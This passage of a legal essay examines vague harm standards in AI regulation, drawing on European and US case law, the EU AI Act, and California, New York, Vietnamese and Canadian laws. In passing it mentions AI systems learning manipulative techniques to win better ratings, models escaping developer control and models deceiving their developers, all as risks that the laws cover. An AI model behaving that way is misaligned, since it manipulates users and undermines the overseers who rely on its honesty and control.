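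The court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that any general category will have "grey areas at the fringes", and that a law is acceptable if it is clear in the large majority of cases. Since at least 1957, France's highest criminal court had also never accepted that a product of this type was not a medicine. A supermarket manager who took proper legal advice should have known that he might be prosecuted.

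In *Cantoni*, the French government argued that an exhaustive list of medicines was impossible because there were thousands of products and the number changed almost daily. Legislators make much the same argument about AI systems today. The argument is reasonable, but in *Cantoni* three decades of rulings had made up for the law's general wording. A company that wants advice on a new AI law has no similar rulings to rely on, so the case supports old vague laws better than new ones.

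The court also lets judges develop an offence over time, provided the result is consistent with the offence's essence and reasonably foreseeable. In *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), it accepted a man's conviction for raping his wife, although English law had long given husbands immunity, because earlier rulings had been eroding that immunity. *R.B. v. Italy* (2026) concerned a conviction for producing child pornography. Italian courts had previously required a real risk that the material would spread, but they dropped this requirement in a new interpretation, and the court found no violation of Article 7. The Italian case shows that courts can sometimes remove a harm-based protection for defendants without new legislation.

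### Liivik v. Estonia

The Estonian government lost *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009) at the European Court of Human Rights. The case concerned an offence inherited from Soviet law. Article 161 of Estonia's criminal code punished officials who intentionally misused their position if this caused "significant damage" to a person, an organization or national interests.

In April 2001 Jaak Liivik, the acting head of the agency that sold state property, signed the sale of 66% of the national railway for about €64 million. The buyer was worried about possible claims from an insolvent wagon depot. It was also worried about five Russian locomotives, which the railway's managers had agreed to buy for $7 million although the buyer planned to use American ones. Liivik promised that the state would cover some of these costs if they arose, but the buyer never claimed anything.

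The State Audit Office thought Liivik had exceeded his authority. Prosecutors declined to open a case in July, and on 14 August the Prosecutor General publicly confirmed that the agreements were lawful. On 10 September the same office opened a criminal case against him. In 2004 a court sentenced him to two years in prison, with eighteen months suspended. The sentence also covered another privatization, but he did not challenge that part before the European court.

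The Estonian courts found that Liivik's promises had put up to €12.5 million of state money at risk, and they treated this risk as damage in itself. They also found that he had caused "moral damage" by casting doubt on his agency's lawfulness and hurting Estonia's reputation abroad. Liivik offered newspaper articles that praised the sale, but the appeal court refused to consider them. It found that his acts did not comply with "the general sense of justice", a phrase very close to the "socialist legal consciousness" of early Soviet courts.

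The European court held unanimously that Estonia had violated Article 7. It noted that Article 161 made it a crime to cause damage and did not mention creating a risk. The Estonian Supreme Court had treated danger as damage in one earlier case but had not explained how to assess it. Liivik's job was to sell the railway, and cancelling the sale would also have been risky.

The court was even more critical of the finding of moral damage. Estonian judges had decided after the event that the damage existed and was significant, a finding that no evidence could prove or disprove. They seemed to assume that any breach of the law by a senior official damaged the state's reputation. On that reading, almost any illegal act by an official could become a crime under Article 161.

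The prosecutors' change of mind also counted against Estonia. If the Prosecutor General thought the sale was lawful, Liivik could hardly have known that it was a crime. This point is a little weaker than the judgment suggests, because Liivik signed the final form of one of the two promises on 21 August, a week after the Prosecutor General's statement. The European court did not think the final form changed the promise substantially, but the Estonian appeal court did.

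The judgment criticised how the Estonian courts had applied the phrase "significant damage", but it did not rule out offences based on it. Estonia's Supreme Court had observed in 2005 that there were criteria for significant financial loss but no objective ones for other kinds of damage. The same is probably true of "significant harm" in AI law. A lawyer can estimate much more easily whether a financial loss is significant than whether a user's emotional dependence is.

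Estonia repealed the offence in 2007. In January of that year, its Supreme Court set a stricter standard of proof for similar crimes. Prosecutors had to say who had suffered damage and show that something had changed in the world. A danger of damage was enough only if the statute said so. These rules would make most harm standards more predictable without requiring the legislature to list every harmful act.

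The outcome of the European test is rather hard to predict, because experienced judges can disagree about what an ordinary person should have foreseen. In 2024 a panel of the court found no violation of Article 7 in the case of Şaban Yasak, whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organization. In May 2026 the court's Grand Chamber reversed this by eleven votes to six, according to ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026).

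### The American doctrine of vagueness

American courts can declare a law void for vagueness under the constitutional guarantee of due process. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restates the two grounds. A law is too vague if it does not give ordinary people a reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits, or if it authorizes or encourages arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement. The European test deals mainly with notice, while the American doctrine also covers the discretion a law gives police and prosecutors.

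The U.S. Supreme Court case *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) shows the danger of arbitrary enforcement. A Jacksonville, Florida, ordinance made it a crime to be one of several types of people, including "rogues and vagabonds" and "habitual loafers". Police arrested two Black men and two white women who were driving to a nightclub together and charged them under the ordinance with "prowling by auto". The court struck down the ordinance because it gave no fair notice, made normally innocent activities criminal, and gave the police "almost unfettered discretion". Like the Soviet orders against "socially harmful" groups, the ordinance let officers pick out someone they considered suspect and then find an offence to charge them with.

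In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the court described guidelines for law enforcement as the more important part of the doctrine. A California law required people loitering or wandering to show "credible and reliable" identification if the police asked. Edward Lawson, a Black man who liked to walk long distances, had been stopped about fifteen times in two years. The court struck down the law because each officer could decide what counted as credible.

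*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is more directly relevant to harm standards because it was about risk. Federal law set a minimum of fifteen years in prison for people caught with a gun who had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included any felony that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges could not consider what the defendant had done in the earlier crimes. They had to imagine an ordinary case of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. The U.S. Supreme Court had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases before it declared the clause void.

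Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Johnson* said the court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. An AI law against products that are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm falls between those laws and the clause struck down in *Johnson*, because the regulator examines a real product but must often estimate its effects on people who have not used it yet.

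Three years later, in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar clause. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, for committing a "crime of violence". Deportation is a civil matter, but four of the five justices in the majority applied the criminal standard because the consequences were so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who provided the fifth vote, wrote separately that "vague laws invite arbitrary power". He pointed out that English courts had once interpreted treason so broadly that people could be executed for expressing unpopular opinions.

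### Does the principle protect companies from regulators?

Most AI laws provide for fines on companies rather than prison sentences for people, so it matters how far the principle of legality applies outside ordinary criminal law. In *The Interconnection of the Rule of Law, European Convention on Human Rights*, Erent Sunko and Dragičević Prtenjača distinguish the narrow principle in Article 7 of the Convention from a broader principle of legality linked to the rule of law.

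Both systems give companies some protection. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against two television networks because the regulator had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. In *G.I.E.M. v. Italy* (2018), the European court found that Italy had violated Article 7 by confiscating land from companies that had not been parties to the related criminal case.

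But American courts are more lenient towards economic regulation. The main authority is *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned an Illinois village that required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A record shop that sold pipes and rolling papers argued that this was too vague. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, mostly because its wording plainly covered at least some of what the shop sold. It also gave several reasons to tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses. Economic rules often deal with a narrower subject, companies can be expected to look up the law before they act, and they may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Civil penalties also do less damage than criminal ones if a court gets the meaning wrong.

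American courts do not always require criminal laws to be precise. US antitrust law makes some unreasonable restraints of trade a crime. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Nash v. United States* (1913), where Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people's fates often depend on whether they correctly estimate "some matter of degree".

In Europe, a legislature cannot avoid Article 7 by calling a punishment a regulatory fine. The European Court of Human Rights uses three criteria from *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976) to decide whether an offence is criminal: how national law classifies it, the nature of the offence, and how severe the penalty could be. The court describes the nature of the offence as the most important. A fine that any company in an industry could face, and that is meant to punish and deter, may therefore be criminal even if a regulator imposes it. In *Menarini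 v. Italy* (2011), the court treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal. The largest fines under the EU's AI Act would very likely count as criminal too.

Companies still do not get every protection that a person charged with murder would. The court said in *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), a case about a tax surcharge, that some fair-trial guarantees apply less strictly outside the core of criminal law. Regulators and criminal courts can sometimes both punish the same conduct. In *Jesus Pinhal v. Portugal*, the criminal courts, the securities regulator and the central bank brought proceedings over the same false information. ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 4/26* (2026) reports that the European court found no violation of the ban on double punishment, because the proceedings were part of an integrated system.

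Article 7 applies only when someone has been found guilty of an offence, so it probably doesn't cover a regulator that uses a residual power to take a dangerous product off the market. The company may still be able to rely on its right to property. "Law" has the same meaning throughout the Convention, so the regulator would need a public and reasonably foreseeable legal basis.

The strongest argument for giving companies less protection is that they can pay for advice. A company that spends a year developing a product has time to ask a lawyer whether it is legal, while a teenager on a street corner in Jacksonville could not ask one whether he was loafing. The European court has applied this reasoning to a cigarette distributor, a seller of food supplements and a publisher. If a company chooses to operate close to the limits of the law for profit, it seems fair for it to bear some of the risk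 of being wrong.

This argument is fairly convincing when a lawyer has past rulings to consult, and Cantoni's lawyer could have read thirty years of them. A lawyer advising on the first case under a new AI law can often say only that there is a risk, which the company already knew. Liivik had the publicly stated view of the country's chief prosecutor, which is better than private legal advice, but he was still charged.

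Legal advice also costs more, relative to income, for a startup with five employees than for a company like Google. And it doesn't prevent arbitrary enforcement. If a hundred companies might have broken a vague rule, even excellent lawyers may not be able to predict which of them the regulator will pursue.

In his *Dimaya* opinion, Gorsuch also challenges the claim that civil penalties are less serious. He points out, in a passage quoted in the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Gorsuch on collateral consequences and due process*, that civil laws can take away people's homes, professional licences and livelihoods. His argument is more convincing for individuals and small firms than for large companies, which can usually survive a fine. But a court that followed it would have to consider a penalty's effect on the defendant rather than rely on the label "civil".

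### Challenges to technology and AI laws

The most important recent ruling on vague harm standards in technology law is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 12 March 2026. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. The law barred companies from using a child's personal information in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or "well-being". Companies could collect unnecessary data only if they had a compelling reason to think this was in the "best interests of children". A similar rule covered dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users' choices. Companies faced penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an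 intentional one.

California argued that these words had ordinary meanings and gave examples such as using a child's data to connect them with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The court thought these cases were too easy. The harder cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and the law did not help companies decide which of these were material. The law also referred to harm to "a child", so a company with millions of young users might be liable if one of them reacted badly. The maker of the companion chatbot described earlier would face the same problem under a law with similar wording.

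The state also pointed out that family courts use the "best interests of the child" standard every day. But a family judge hears evidence about one child, whereas a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its product. The court concluded that the phrase lost its meaning at that scale. This is perhaps the most useful part of the ruling for AI law, because legislators often borrow standards from areas where a judge looks at one case at a time.

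The requirement that companies know, or have reason to know, of the harm did not help either, because such a requirement does little if nobody can say which results are forbidden. It can make a law fairer if the forbidden result is clear, as when a shop has reason to know that a customer will make illegal drugs.

The ruling has limits. The court upheld a preliminary injunction, so it found only that NetChoice was likely to win on these provisions. It also stressed that vagueness rules are stricter where a law may affect speech, so it might be more lenient with a safety rule for warehouse robots. And it lifted the lower court's injunction on most of the rest of the act. Johnson (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the law for the children's charity Common Sense Media, emphasizes this side of the decision in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*.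 But Marmor (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* that other states' laws use the same disputed terms and may now face challenges.

The trial court, however, rejected NetChoice's vagueness challenge to one fairly open standard in the act, which required companies to estimate users' ages with a "reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" of how they handled data. Companies that were unsure could also avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. Having a clear way to comply makes a vague standard much less threatening.

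Elon Musk's company xAI has brought two challenges to AI-specific laws. One is to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the lawsuit as mainly about trade secrets and compelled speech. But xAI also argued that the law was too vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

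In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Vagueness was probably always a weak argument against this law. Companies can't easily tell how detailed a "high-level" summary must be, but they know they have to publish one, and they don't have to predict whether their products will harm anybody.

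xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. This suggests that the law is workable, though it does not prove that regulators will accept what those companies publish.

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's SB24-205. The law requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI objects that the statute does not adequately define any of these three terms. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) lists due process among xAI's several constitutional claims.

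The US Justice Department joined the lawsuit on 24 April, when the court had not yet ruled on xAI's claims. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that it intervened on equal protection grounds, so it added little to the argument about vagueness.

The objection to "reasonable care" seems the weakest of the three, since courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for well over a century. But most of those cases involved familiar activities like driving or medicine, where a court can compare the defendant's conduct with what careful people usually do. There is less agreement about what a careful AI developer does to prevent discrimination, so xAI's complaint may be stronger now than it would be after ten years of rulings.

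## Where do AI laws rely on open harm standards?

Nearly every AI law mentions harm, but few punish a company simply for causing it. Among the laws on the books in December 2026, open harm standards create liability mainly in the European Union's ban on manipulation and in Vietnam's AI law. Lawmakers also use such standards to exempt harmless systems, to let regulators act against products that break no rule, or to specify which disasters companies must plan for. American legislators tried a broader duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" and then retreated from it.

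The European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the AI Act in mid-2026 with a regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Omnibus added two bans, strengthened the AI Office (the European Commission's enforcement arm for AI) and postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Two of the Act's harm clauses, Articles 6(3) and 82, cover only high-risk systems, so they do not apply to any systems yet.

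### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a), the ban that might catch the companion chatbot, creates liability. A regulator has to prove the manipulative technique, the distorted behaviour and the actual or likely significant harm. It must also show that the three are connected, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 require only a "plausible causal link". That is a fairly low bar for a ban that regulators should read narrowly under the same guidelines.

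The test for distorted behaviour is less open than its wording suggests. That wording comes almost unchanged from the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, so lawyers can consult about twenty years of rulings on it. There are no comparable rulings on "significant harm", because courts applying the directive decide whether a trader distorted a consumer's choice, not how badly the consumer suffered.

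The Commission's guidelines interpret "purposefully manipulative" more broadly than most readers probably would. A system can fall under the ban without anyone intending the manipulation, if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or if manipulation earned it better ratings from the people whose feedback shaped it. Companies can at least read this interpretation before they act.

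Other passages narrow the ban. A chatbot that occasionally invents facts may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health and elections. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines treat dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. A design that makes it hard to cancel a subscription would therefore not usually be banned.

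Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the regulator does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A dependent teenager would fit this clause more easily than a lonely adult, though a lawyer could argue that loneliness is a social situation.

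*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes the Act's approach to risk as top-down because the legislators assessed the risk themselves instead of leaving others to do so after the event. This description fits some of the bans. For example, a company that builds a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet breaks Article 5(1)(e), whether or not anyone is harmed. The description fits the two manipulation bans much less well, because a regulator still has to judge the harm case by case.

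Companies cannot rely fully on the non-binding guidelines for the EU AI Act. *AI Act in practice*, from heise online, attributes the need for them to the Act's many undefined legal terms. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that followed the guidelines carefully could still lose in court, though its good faith would probably reduce the fine.

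### Who enforces the ban

The Omnibus moved many of the most important cases from national regulators to the AI Office. The office alone now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The companion chatbot company would therefore answer to the AI Office if it had trained its own model, but usually to a national authority if it had licensed one.

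A single enforcer for the largest developers should make decisions more consistent. The procedure also gives companies some protection. Before finding a violation, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file, except for confidential and internal documents. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the penalties. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

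Enforcement by the AI Office has two weaknesses. The office is legally part of the Commission, so the same institution writes the guidelines, investigates companies and fines them, and its decisions get no independent review until they reach court. The office can also close a case by making a company's promises binding, which is quicker than a full decision but gives other companies less guidance on what "significant harm" means.

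For most companies, the maximum fine for violating Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), it is whichever is lower. The Omnibus created a category for small mid-cap companies and gave them the lower limit only for lesser violations. An SME with a turnover of €40 million could therefore pay at most €2.8 million for unlawful manipulation, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could pay €35 million, which makes an unclear ban a much greater threat to the mid-cap.

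The legislators seem to have recognized how severe these penalties are. In a recital (one of the explanatory notes that open an EU law), they accept that penalties for the two new bans may be criminal in nature and remind member states not to punish the same conduct twice.

### Two new bans without a harm test

The new bans cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. They have applied since 2 December 2026. Under these bans, a regulator does not have to prove significant harm, because legislators already decided that such material is harmful. The recitals list the body parts that count as intimate, exclude cartoonish depictions, and state that brightening an existing picture is not a violation.

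The bans are less precise about software built for another purpose that can also produce such images. Its provider breaks the law if producing them is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals suggest measures such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

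The maker of an image generator therefore knows which result to prevent, but not exactly how hard it has to try. Drivers are in much the same position under negligence law. The chatbot company is worse off because it does not know how much dependence is too much.

The way the EU introduced these bans also fits the principle of legality well. When "nudification" apps spread, legislators named the practice, published the text and gave companies over four months to adapt. By contrast, a Shanghai court in 2001 stretched an existing offence to cover a man who had sent fake anthrax letters, less than two weeks before the legislature adopted a suitable one.

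### Harm as a way out of the high-risk rules

Article 6(3) is a harm filter. An annex to the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing people's credit. A system on the list escapes the high-risk duties if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The filter applies to systems that:

- perform a narrow procedural task
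- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing human review
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, while software that ranks the applicants would not. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

This is far more specific than the Soviet and Chinese filters, which left judges to decide whether an act was trivial. But it is not entirely clear how the general test relates to the four conditions. One sentence exempts systems without a significant risk, and the next applies that exemption where any one condition is met. A provider could conclude that meeting one condition is enough, and a regulator could reply that the system must also actually be low-risk. The European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on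 the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and in a review of the Act that year it acknowledged that some concepts still needed clarifying.

The provider makes the first decision, which is unusual for a harm filter. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and a regulator can later disagree and order it to comply. Under Article 80, the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to evade the rules, so an honest mistake should normally lead only to an order. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus left the test unchanged but reduced the information that providers must register.

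The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. AI used solely for purposes like convenience, automation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts. But under the next paragraph, any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" still counts, whatever its purpose. For example, a manufacturer might use AI for convenience, to decide on which floor an empty lift should wait, but it still has to find out whether a fault could send the lift off with its doors open. Letting danger override purpose seems reasonable here, because engineers can test what happens when a component fails much more easily than a company can predict emotional dependence.

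### Powers over systems that break no rule

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers "AI systems presenting a risk", a term whose definition it borrows from EU product law. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if it could damage health, safety or other protected interests more than is "reasonable and acceptable" for its use. A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* applies Article 79's procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that violate transparency rules and present a risk.

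Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a suspected risk is enough for a national authority to evaluate an AI system, but the authority must also find that the system breaks the Act before ordering the company to repair, withdraw or recall it. If other EU countries or the Commission object to a national measure, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the EU AI Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". The authority can require the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk from every copy of the system on the EU market.

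Those phrases are among the most open in the Act. Almost any policy goal could be an aspect of the public interest, and Article 82 does not say how serious the risk must be. But the authority must first carry out an Article 79 evaluation, so it should presumably look for a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. It must also consult the national body that protects fundamental rights and immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then hears the company and decides whether the measure is justified, though the article sets no firm deadline.

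The Soviet comparison is weak here, because Article 82 does not make the company's past conduct wrongful. A company that complied with every rule should not be fined for selling the system, though it could be fined for defying the order. It may still lose a great deal of money on the product. The argument for accepting this loss is the same as for the toy that passes every test and still chokes children. Someone has to be able to stop the sales before the legislature can act.

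Article 82 has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, so Article 93 is the residual power that matters most in December 2026. It gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose models. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, broadly a risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely. It can also restrict or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission does not always need to find a violation first, but a provider that refuses can be fined under Article 101 up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

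### America's retreat from "unreasonable risk"

California nearly adopted a much more open standard in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It gave concrete examples of critical harm, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. But it also covered other grave harms to public safety "of comparable severity".

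In a case over an unlisted harm, the state's attorney general would therefore have had to persuade a court on two open questions: whether the harm was as bad as the listed ones, and whether the risk of it was unreasonable. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. Newsom's main objection in his veto message was that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings; he did not focus on vagueness.

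California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses harm for something else. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
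- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

Under the law, large developers must publish a plan for managing such a risk, follow the plan, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. The law does not directly forbid a company to create the risk. To win a case, the attorney general usually has to prove that a company failed to meet one of these requirements, not that its model was unreasonably dangerous. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

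This law uses harm mainly to define what companies must think and write about. This is a fifth use of harm, alongside creating liability, filling gaps, filtering out harmless acts and supporting a residual power. A vague definition does less damage here, because a developer that is unsure whether a risk is "material" can include it in the plan. The definition matters more for incident reports, because the duty to report covers some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer can protect itself by reporting when in doubt.

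New York's law changed in a similar way. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 omits this ban and largely follows California's approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, also resembles California's law but adds annual independent audits from 2028.

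Colorado has also moved away from an open standard. In May 2026 its legislature replaced SB24-205, the law xAI had challenged, before the duty of "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination took effect. The new law is due to start in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of automated decisions. Companies can tell much more easily whether they have sent a notice than whether they have taken reasonable care.

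The AI industry lobbied hard against the earlier versions, so concern for legality alone does not explain these changes. The changes also have a drawback, because a developer that publishes an honest but weak safety plan and follows it may comply with SB 53 even if most experts think its model is too dangerous to release. Other law, such as negligence, would still apply if somebody was hurt.

### Vietnam and Canada

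Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, belongs to a legal system that still defines crime as an act dangerous to society. The law bans using faked or simulated people and events to manipulate others deliberately and systematically, if this causes serious harm. It also bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. It defines high-risk systems by the significant harm they could do, but also provides for the prime minister to issue a list of them, so it combines a material definition with a formal one.

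Vietnam's ban on manipulation is in one way narrower than the EU's, because it requires a deliberate act. Its ban on dangerous fake content is much more worrying, because it does not require actual harm and because Chinese prosecutors have used interests like "public order" against government critics. Ministries can impose administrative penalties, but a criminal prosecution needs an offence in the 2015 criminal code, which does not allow punishment by analogy. A company can complain to the authority or sue in an administrative court, but these courts work under Communist Party leadership, so an appeal is likely to be a weaker check than in the EU.

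Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, came closer to creating a true harm crime. It would have criminalized making an AI system available, without lawful excuse, if its use caused serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to someone's property. The prosecution would have had to prove that the defendant knew such harm was likely or was reckless about it. A person could have been imprisoned for up to five years less a day, and a company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was higher. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament.

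The Canadian offence had the harshest penalty of all these clauses but also demanded the most proof. A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was a real victim and a guilty mind, whereas an EU regulator can fine a company over harm that was only likely and that nobody intended. For the chatbot company, the main danger would have been internal reports of users in crisis, because they would show that it knew.

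### Who decides, and who can overrule them

| Clause | Job | First decision | Consequence | Appeal or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Creates liability | AI Office or national authority | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Court of Justice or national courts |
| EU, Article 6(3), from December 2027 | Harm filter | Provider, then a regulator | Exemption; up to €15 million or 3% for deliberate evasion | Court of Justice or national courts |
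| EU, Article 79 | Starts an evaluation | AI Office or national authority | Repair, withdrawal or recall if the system breaks the Act | Commission in disputes between countries, then courts |
| EU, Article 82, once high-risk rules apply | Residual power | National authority | Order to remove the risk | Commission, then courts |
| EU, Article 51(1)(b) | Extends duties to equivalent models | Commission | Safety duties; up to €15 million or 3% for later violations | Reassessment after six months; Court of Justice |
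| California, SB 53 | Defines what to plan for and report | Court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | Higher state courts |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Defines what to plan for and report | Court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Higher state courts |
| Vietnam, AI law | Creates liability | Ministries, or a criminal court | Administrative penalties, damages or prosecution | Complaint, then courts under party leadership |
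| Canada, abandoned bill | Creates liability | Criminal court | Prison, or up to C$25 million or 5% of revenue | Higher courts |

### Is the power over "equivalent" models an analogy clause?

Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act is the EU clause that looks most like an analogy clause. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact are "equivalent", either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

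The Commission's reasoning resembles a Soviet court's. It takes a model that does not meet the ordinary test, compares it with models that do, and applies the same rules because they are alike. The justification is also similar, since legislators cannot foresee every way to build a powerful model, just as Kursky thought the drafters of the 1922 code could not foresee every crime. A developer might, for example, find a way to match the best models with much less computing power.

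The comparison is also hard to make precisely. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, so a system that is equivalent now could be well behind months later. Annex XIII lists criteria for the Commission to consider, such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users, without specifying their relative weight. Its one clear numerical threshold is a presumption of high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can amend these criteria unless Parliament or the Council objects.

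But the effect on a developer differs from the effect on a Soviet defendant, who learned at trial that an act already committed was punishable. The developer learns from the Commission's decision that it has new duties, and can be fined only if it then fails to meet them. Its earlier release of the model is not treated as an offence. The developer can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice, and after six months can ask the Commission to reassess the model if there are new reasons to do so.

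The word "equivalent" also requires a closer match than the Soviet codes did. A court looking for the "most similar" crime will always find one, however weak the resemblance, but the Commission may find that a model is not equivalent to any in the class. In this respect the clause is closer to Denmark's "entirely comparable acts".

Article 51(1)(b) uses the same method as an analogy clause but does not share its main injustice. It could still be unfair if the Commission designated one of two similar models and ignored the other, because the first developer would have to pay for tests that its competitor avoided. A court could review this inconsistency, but the developer's case would be harder to prove because Annex XIII does not assign weights to its criteria.

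The ordinary test in Article 51(1)(a) may be riskier for developers than designation as "equivalent", because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test. The compute threshold creates only a presumption, so on a literal reading a model below it can also meet the test if its capabilities match the most advanced ones. The Commission could conclude months later that the provider should have recognized this, and fine it for failing to notify. That provider would have a stronger complaint about lack of fair notice than a provider the Commission had designated.

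## Have open standards been enforced arbitrarily in AI cases?

The clearest examples of arbitrary enforcement against AI companies so far come from the US federal government in 2026, and they had little to do with harm clauses in AI laws. Officials used export controls, procurement law and informal requests, and kept most of their criteria secret. A Chinese prosecution for obscenity and California's lawsuit against OpenAI are closer to the problem of vaguely defined harm. The European Union's AI Act is still too new to provide much evidence.

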